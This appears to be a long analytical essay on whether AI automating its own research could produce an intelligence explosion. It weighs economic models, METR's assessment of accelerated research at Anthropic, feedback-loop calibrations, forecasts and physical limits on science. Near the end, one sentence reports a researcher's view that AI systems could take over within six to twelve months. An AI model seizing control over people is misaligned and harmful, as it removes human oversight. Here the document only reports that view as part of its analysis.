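This arithmetic assumes that nothing can make up for the missing tenth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a model in which other work can partly compensate. A laboratory that is short of good judgement about which experiment to run, for instance, might run more of them. Human researchers also move over to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does a share α of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, research output can rise by at most

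(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ now measures how well one research task can replace another. When α is 0.9 and σ is zero, the limit is ten, as in the example. With the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, it is about 370. So ten per cent of the work could be a severe obstacle or a fairly minor one, and the difference depends on a number that is hard to measure.

The limit also rises as AI learns to do more. An explosion in this model needs AI to become both more efficient and able to do more kinds of task. If only efficiency improves, ever more copies of the AI end up waiting for people to finish the same tasks. If only the range of tasks grows, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread too thinly across them. Tadepalli calculates the returns to research separately for each kind of progress, and both must be above one for an explosion. The estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for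 efficiency, but both have wide margins that extend below one. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of them, so hard-to-automate tasks were usually not the main obstacle.

The estimate for the range of tasks relies on a trend measured by the AI evaluation organisation METR: the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling lets AI complete the same fraction of the remaining tasks. But a task can be hard for reasons other than its length. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute and training compute, so 49 per cent is the chance of an explosion only if neither limits progress.

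As long as automation keeps spreading, the tasks that AI cannot yet do delay an acceleration. They would prevent it only if AI stopped learning to do new tasks while the remaining ones were still important and had no substitute.

### Data and ceilings

AI companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have another source of data, because a model can make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, since an AI agent can change a program and measure whether it runs better. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to hold back AI's abilities in other fields than to hold back the feedback loop. However, the AI researcher Beren Millidge,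 whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, attributes most progress in algorithms to better data, which goes further than Epoch AI's view. Some of those gains, such as filtering bad text from the training data, may be available only once.

Some software can't improve much further. For example, if a kernel (a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip) already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, even a superintelligence can only double its speed. A similar limit applies when AI can improve only one part of a process. Suppose two parts of a training run each account for half the cost. Making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55 per cent of what it was, so the whole run becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part cost nothing, the run would only be twice as efficient.

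Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress accelerates while AI works through the improvements it is good at, then slows when other things limit it. While it lasts, a growth spurt would look much like the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

Training compute can also limit progress, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality beyond the level of training compute adds nothing. With training compute at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing until the company buys more chips. Past inventions may have worked best in large training runs only because researchers expected more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them.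 AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could look for other methods.

The ceiling for AI software as a whole is probably much further away than for a single kernel. Davidson and Houlden estimate it by comparison with the human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a person carries out about 10^24 operations in thirty years of learning. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations to train, so learning as efficiently as a person would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They then guess how far AI could surpass human learning efficiency. Better teaching material might be worth a factor of 3 to 300, for example, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. In total, they estimate that AI software could improve between a million-fold and 10^16-fold before reaching the ceiling. These numbers are barely more than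 guesses, but if even the low one is roughly right, the ceiling would stop an acceleration only after it had started.

### Checkable work and everything else

AI may improve unevenly because it learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so the loop could speed up while the broad ones lag behind.

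The feedback loop could stall if AI research depends on abilities that are hard to train. Checking whether a program runs faster takes minutes, but finding out whether a new kind of model is worth building at full size is slow and expensive. If progress depends mainly on the second kind of question, an AI that is good only at the first will produce only a temporary burst of progress.

Narrow progress could also lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve its benchmark scores might come across a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either would help in fields where answers are hard to check.

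### How large would the acceleration be?

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation combines several of these limits. It begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labour. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, with different values for four inputs each time.

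| Input | Low | Middle | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Researchers' guesses and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Data on computer vision, heavily adjusted |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with the brain, mostly guesswork |
| Doublings of pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement |

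The returns to research fall steadily as software improves, and reach zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and extra computing power each contributed half of recent AI progress, so a year with six years' worth of software progress counts as three years of overall AI progress.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
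| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works. In a variant where AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, partly because they chose more favourable inputs for that variant.

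With the middle values in their formula, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, which cuts the time software takes to double from three months to about eleven days. The feedback loop then raises the pace by less than a fifth at its peak, before the pace slowly declines as the returns fall below one. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with four times at the old rate. This pattern is typical, and more dramatic results need high returns and a distant ceiling.

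The returns still matter a great deal. If they start at 0.4 and everything else stays the same, the eightfold jump produces only seven full doublings in the first year, because each doubling takes much longer than the last. That value is at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, but Ho and Whitfill's spending figures also imply it for the lowest of their central estimates.

Davidson and Houlden reach the middle value of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They raise it to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable. They then lower it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to find new algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. They keep the reduction for experimental compute to a quarter, arguing that near-frontier experiments matter most and that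 companies have not been able to run more of these, since models grew along with the supply of chips. If that reduction were two thirds, as the spending figures suggest, and the other proportional adjustments stayed the same, the result would be about 0.5.

Limited compute for experiments is therefore the obstacle most likely to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, and it could also shrink the initial jump. Retraining would mostly slow the acceleration, and a distant ceiling would limit how far it goes. Hard-to-automate tasks affect when it begins, since the simulation starts only after AI has taken over all the research. The simulation also treats AI ability as a single number, so it leaves out the possibility that AI improves only at work that can be checked.

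The simulation's assumption of a fixed stock of chips is conservative, because AI companies would presumably keep buying more, which would add to progress and ease the shortage of experiments. But new data centres depend on people outside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

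## Does the evidence so far show a fast takeoff?

AI progress has sped up since late 2025, and AI itself is probably now the main reason. It is much less clear whether the speed-up will sustain itself, because a feedback loop too weak to cause a fast takeoff could also have produced it.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A small team from METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

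### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR received no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

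Most of the evidence that METR could publish concerns Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
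| Anthropic's index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the main estimate because it accounts only for errors in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how the difficulty of the test questions is assumed to be distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

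METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is only the index catching up to what its models could already do. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poorer guide to real capability. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster.

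It is also hard to tell a lasting change from a single jump. A leap with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the data from Anthropic's released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. METR considers them only to make a lasting change more plausible. The estimate has also risen as more models were added, from about 1.7 when Anthropic published the technical documentation for a recent Haiku model to 1.9 with the newest internal models.

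Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The evidence above therefore doesn't show what convinced METR. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

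The hidden evidence may well be stronger than the index. But METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot tell which one they would choose. The team was not unanimous about the doubling.

Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's for months, but the public could not see this. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

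Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its securities filing in early November. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

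### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

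The 80 per cent applies to the increase, so AI has somewhat less than doubled the pace of progress. Suppose progress used to run at one unit a year and now runs at two. AI accounts for 0.8 of the added unit, so the pace without AI would be 1.2 units a year. Progress with AI is about 1.7 times as fast as that.

AI progress has accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves, such as a straight line and a hyperbola, to past scores and checking how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method can raise the growth rate for a while, just as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would, so faster progress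 is weak evidence for such a loop unless someone also shows where the gains came from. METR tried to show this, but Anthropic redacted most of the relevant material.

Growth in AI companies' revenue, which matters to the loop because revenue buys chips, has a similar problem. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company's did, because Anthropic made up more and more of the total. For example, if two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

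AI at Anthropic currently helps people with their work more than it works on its own. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Takeoff begins when AI matches human researchers, so at Anthropic it had not begun by October 2026. The evidence comes from the period before takeoff, so any conclusion about the takeoff itself is an extrapolation.

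### From more code to faster research

Companies' figures on how much work AI does are much larger than the change in the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the new code in Anthropic's production software.

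Eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much research, because researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated the possible effect on research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula for combining different kinds of work, implies that eight times as much code raises research output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Any help with tasks other than coding would raise output further.

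The result depends little on how well coding can substitute for other work. As with labour and chips, σ measures this, and the Cobb-Douglas model sets it to 1. Eight times as much code implies 2.7 times as much research if σ is 0.5, and 2.9 times as much if σ is 2. These figures are close because two effects nearly cancel. When coding is a poorer substitute, faster coding helps research less, but eight times as much code also implies that AI has sped up coding more. The speedup would be about 23 times if σ is 0.5, compared with about five times if σ is 2.

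Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer programs, or if people now code ideas they would once have rejected after a minute's thought, the eightfold figure overstates the gain. If coding takes half of researchers' time and useful code still requires just as much of their other work, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of useful code. So either the other work is not such a strict bottleneck, or much of the additional code contributes very little. Kwa presents the argument as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

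Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system in October, their estimates of the gain from its most capable internal model averaged about twelvefold. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little information about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

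A twelvefold gain at the desk and a twofold gain in the company's progress could both be right. Cotra works backwards from the doubling to the speed-up in labour that it would need:

1. Capability depends on algorithms and on training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
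2. Better algorithms need both labour and experimental compute. If the two are equally important, in the Cobb-Douglas sense, labour must speed up by the square of that number, which is between four and nine.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Several months into the acceleration, the necessary speed-up is therefore higher again, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up is worth far more than a team ten times the size, because people on a larger team duplicate work and have to wait for each other. The speed-up is more like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day.

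We can also run the same calculation forwards from Kwa's figure. If labour is 2.8 times as productive, algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress is only about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of what METR considers likely. The difference from METR's central figure may come from what Kwa left out, since AI also helps with work other than coding and had improved since the spring, when Anthropic measured the code. But METR's central figure may also be too high. Cotra's number does not settle this, because it starts from METR's doubling, and the only independent support for it is the poll.

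The subtitle of Cotra's post makes a more dramatic claim, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The acceleration compounds only if each gain in capability speeds up research enough to bring the next gain sooner.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Two calibrations from autumn 2026 address that condition. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They calculate that this would require each one-point gain in capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by 15 per cent. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, so the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

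The threshold can be understood as the extra research effort needed to gain the next point at the same pace. Ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to rise by about 15 per cent for every point gained through better algorithms. When the AI improves by a point, it adds 9 per cent, and the company has to supply the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

Each point gained therefore produces another 9/15, or 0.6, of a point. That 0.6 produces a further 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5. The 0.6 plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's uranium pile. So if people and chips keep growing at their old rates, progress in this model eventually stops accelerating, at 2.5 times the pace it would have had without AI's help.

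| k | Eventual pace compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

This removes most of the apparent conflict between METR's finding and the calibration. A doubling of the pace is roughly what a loop below the threshold would produce. If AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, k is about 0.4, provided the pace has already settled. The pace may still be rising, since the effect takes time to build up, so the true k could be higher. METR's measurement is evidence that the loop has become important, but not that k has reached one.

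The table also shows why a loop below the threshold is not necessarily reassuring. If a one-point gain began to raise research productivity by 12 per cent instead of 9, k would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and the eventual pace would double again. Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the return has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their estimate of 9 per cent is only as reliable as the engineers' reports it is based on. If those reports amounted to a threefold gain in productivity, a sixfold gain over the same period would have been enough to reach the threshold. That gain would have to be in the productivity of research as a whole, including the experiments. Estimates of the gain in labour alone run from less than threefold to twelvefold, and under Cotra's assumptions even a twelvefold gain in labour would raise the productivity of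 research as a whole only about 3.5-fold, which is short of the sixfold needed.

If the returns to research were 1.7 instead of one, and a given gain in efficiency still produced the same gain in capability, 9 per cent would be enough. Some estimates of these returns for AI software are that high.

Some sceptics put the loop much further from the threshold. In *Where's the intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach it. If that refers to the same ratio, k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would eventually speed up progress by 11 to 25 per cent. METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, is compatible with this, but its main estimate is hard to reconcile with it. Almost no correction to the engineers' reports would close a gap that large, though one might close the smaller gap that Cunningham and colleagues calculate.

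Tadepalli, whose model produced an explosion in 49 per cent of simulations, rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Because the model leaves out this assumption, gains in efficiency alone are not enough to produce an explosion in it.

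The 95 per cent intervals for the returns run from 0.60 to 8.22 for the range of tasks and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so the data are compatible with a wide range of outcomes. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Knowing that rate would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs together would resolve 24 per cent. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

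However, an explosion in this model need not be a fast takeoff. With returns of 1.07, the central estimate for efficiency, doubling cumulative research effort eventually raises the pace of progress by only 5 per cent, so doubling the pace would take about fourteen such doublings. With returns at the top of the efficiency interval, and a range of tasks that grows at least as quickly, each doubling of effort would nearly triple the pace. The 49 per cent includes both cases, although progress would probably feel explosive only in the second.

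The two calibrations differ mainly because they describe the loop at different times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps now, when people still do much of the research, while Tadepalli's condition describes where the trends lead in the long run, once AI can do nearly all the tasks. Both could be right, since the loop could be below the threshold today and cross it in a few years. Tadepalli also leaves out experimental compute, whereas a shortage of chips for experiments would lower the productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues are trying to estimate.

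METR also looked for obstacles and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is one of the most important findings in the assessment, and one of the hardest to evaluate, because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks. It also covers only a year, and a limit that matters once AI labour has grown a hundredfold might not show up while researchers are ten times as productive.

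Better measurements may be difficult to get. Models now solve so many of the test problems on Anthropic's benchmarks that the scores have little room to rise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the research abilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure as they improve. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, their spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Publishing these figures would narrow down k considerably, but it would also reveal some of what Anthropic wanted to keep from its competitors.

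### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025, before the acceleration started. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path towards it, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. The researchers disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

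The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and 25 agreed to take part. They also defined an intelligence explosion for the participants as growth that becomes self-sustaining past a certain point, and the calibrations leave open whether that happens. So the count of twenty is better evidence that informed people worry about automated research than that an explosion is likely.

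The split between companies and universities has at least two possible explanations. Company researchers may know more, since they see internal models and data that outsiders lack. Or people who expect explosive progress may be more likely to work at AI companies. The interviews can't show how much each contributes. Seventeen participants also expected companies and governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that keeping systems private affects measurement, because the case for a lasting acceleration depended heavily on models that nobody outside the company could use.

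METR's assessment surprised some forecasters who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

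On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In every forecast in the update, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the earliest forecast gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. The new forecasts give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Since both events could fall in the same year, these forecasts imply a substantial chance of something close to a fast takeoff.

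Others moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found that many people remained sceptical.

These forecasts do not independently confirm the acceleration. The AI Futures Project based its update mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and many of the other forecasters were reacting to METR's report. If the pace at Anthropic turned out to be 1.3 times the old rate instead of twice, much of the reason for the new dates would disappear, however many people had adopted them. The forecasts do add a judgement about what comes next, which depends on k. If k stays near a half, progress should continue at about its present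 speed, but if k passes one in 2027, progress should look something like Cotra's extrapolation.

### Progress without an explosion

The economist Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that whether an explosion happens may matter less than people assume. Anthropic's figures give this some support. At twice the old pace, ten years' worth of AI progress takes five years, even if the acceleration stops now. An advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, which took about three years, would take eighteen months. If AI needs only two or three more advances of that size to surpass human researchers, it will do so around the end of the decade, even if k never reaches one.

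An explosion would change the timing and widen the gaps between rivals. A company six months behind today is missing about a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If one year brought ten years' worth of progress, the fastest case that Davidson and Houlden considered reasonably likely, a six-month lag would put it five years' worth of progress behind. People would also have much less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

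The country with a thirty-year lead in medicines, batteries and aircraft has less reason to care which of these happens. If an AI that is better at AI research is also better at chemistry and engineering, a rival whose AI surpasses human researchers in 2031 threatens that lead almost as much as one whose AI does so in 2028.

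## Would AI that surpasses human researchers master the rest of science quickly?

An AI that outdid every human researcher would make scientific thinking fast and plentiful. But scientists also grow cells, wait for telescope time, recruit patients and apply for permits, and extra thinking would speed up this work less, or not at all. The third step of the claim therefore depends on how much of science is thinking, and that share is much larger in number theory than in cancer research.

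### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, bases its case for a technology explosion on the gap between the growth rates of human and AI research effort. It estimates that human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year and AI research effort at least 25-fold a year, measured by how many people it would take to do the same work. While AI does only a small part of the research, its growth adds little to the total. But if people and AI each do one unit of research this year, next year people will do 1.04 units and AI will do 25, so the total will rise about 13-fold.

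In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing when AI matches human research effort, and there is no feedback loop in software. AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year, but that is still a ten-million-fold increase over ten years.

Ten million times the research effort would bring less than ten million times the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and new ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects using the Jones model. They calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade, or roughly double every year, for that decade to bring as much progress as a century at the old pace.

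A simplified version of the model shows where a number of this size comes from. In this version, today's research effort is one unit a year, and researchers never duplicate each other's work (a λ of 1). Effort that grows by 4 per cent a year adds up to about 1,260 units over a century, while effort that doubles every year adds up to about 1,480 units in ten years. Ideas get harder to find on both paths, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because the same advances take the same amount of research on either path.

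Duplication slows the fast path more, because far more researchers are working at the same time. With a λ of 0.5, research effort would have to rise about 25,000-fold instead of a little under a thousandfold. The ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario is still more than enough, so the argument holds as far as thinking is concerned. That increase brings about 320 years' worth of progress in a decade if λ is 1, and about 220 years' if λ is 0.5.

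The argument is weakest on experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for them by requiring ten times as much research effort, which assumes that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If experiments and thinking are complements, as chips and labour may be in AI research, a fixed number of laboratories sets a maximum pace, and even a thousandfold surplus of thinking would not speed up the fields that have reached it.

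One of their replies is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. This may be true of the average, but the average is a poor guide to any particular lead. For example, a country that made a century's worth of progress in mathematics wouldn't thereby catch up with a rival thirty years ahead in medicines.

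Their better reply is that abundant AI thinking would change how scientists do experiments. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour choosing the most useful experiments, reanalysing old data and replacing some experiments with simulations. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which might have taken millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. Where nobody has collected such data, there is much less to base a simulation on.

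### Robots that build robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In their scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Very fast physicists might manage the theory in that time, but the Manhattan Project also had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium. For technology as a whole to advance ten times as fast, construction would have to speed up too.

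This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse add a further step, the industrial explosion. In this step, industry grows faster and faster because it can build more of itself. Today, a factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate and repair them. If AI and dextrous robots could do almost all of that work, robots could mine the materials, make the parts, and assemble more robots, factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even every few months. They don't rule out doubling times of days or weeks, because bacteria and other living things copy themselves much faster than every few months.

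A lack of energy would not stop industrial growth soon. People use the equivalent of about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and solar panels on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now. If industry and its energy use doubled every year, it would take between six and seven years to reach that level.

The cost of robots is a more immediate obstacle, but it might fall as the price of solar panels has. The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold, which is a fall of about 27 per cent for every doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same curve, building a thousand times as many would cut the price of each to about a twenty-fifth of its starting level. Nobody knows whether they would, since a robot has many more moving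 parts than a solar panel.

The industrial explosion could relieve many shortages in science, because robots could build laboratories and run them day and night. But it would start slowly, with people building the first capable robots in existing factories. Even if the stock of robots then doubled every year, a thousandfold increase would take ten years. In the first year or two after superintelligence, science would mostly depend on the laboratories, instruments and factories that people had already built.

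### What can't more intelligence speed up?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, suggests asking how much additional intelligence helps with a problem, just as economists ask how much an air force gains from one more pilot. He calls this gain the marginal returns to intelligence. The returns are high when a problem needs a cleverer idea and low when it needs something else that is in short supply, just as another pilot adds very little to an air force that has run out of planes.

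Time is often the scarce resource in research. Cells take time to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human studies can take years or decades. A smarter researcher can't make cells divide faster but may need fewer rounds of experiments.

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. A chemist could mix half of them together, test the mixture, keep whichever half contains the active chemical, and repeat. This takes ten tests and ten weeks. The chemist could instead number the chemicals from 0 to 1,023 in binary and test ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second contains every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the chemicals don't interfere with each other, each result gives one digit of the active chemical's number. This also takes ten tests, but only one week.

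So good planning can replace a lot of waiting, and a superintelligence would presumably find such plans where people haven't. But no plan can produce the answer in less than a week. And when a question depends on the previous answer, work on it can't start until that answer is in, however many laboratories are free.

Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, because accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. They might find overlooked clues in old data, but that data can't distinguish between two theories that predict the same result for every experiment so far.

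Chaotic systems set a stricter limit. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would then allow about ten more doublings before the error becomes too large, extending the forecast by twenty days. Instruments a million times as precise would add only another twenty days. A superintelligence could improve the instruments and the model, but each extra day of warning would require about 40 per cent more precision than the one before. Settling mathematical questions about the equations doesn't help much either. OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can blow up has not made next month's weather any easier to predict.

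Amodei concludes that these limits would hold AI back heavily at first, but that it would later find ways around many of them. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method, arguably drives more than half of the progress in biology. Amodei thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

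The evidence for this is partly historical. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. In that case, they do seem to have lacked an idea. But a list of famous successes leaves out the good ideas that failed in the laboratory, so it probably makes ideas look scarcer relative to experiments than they are.

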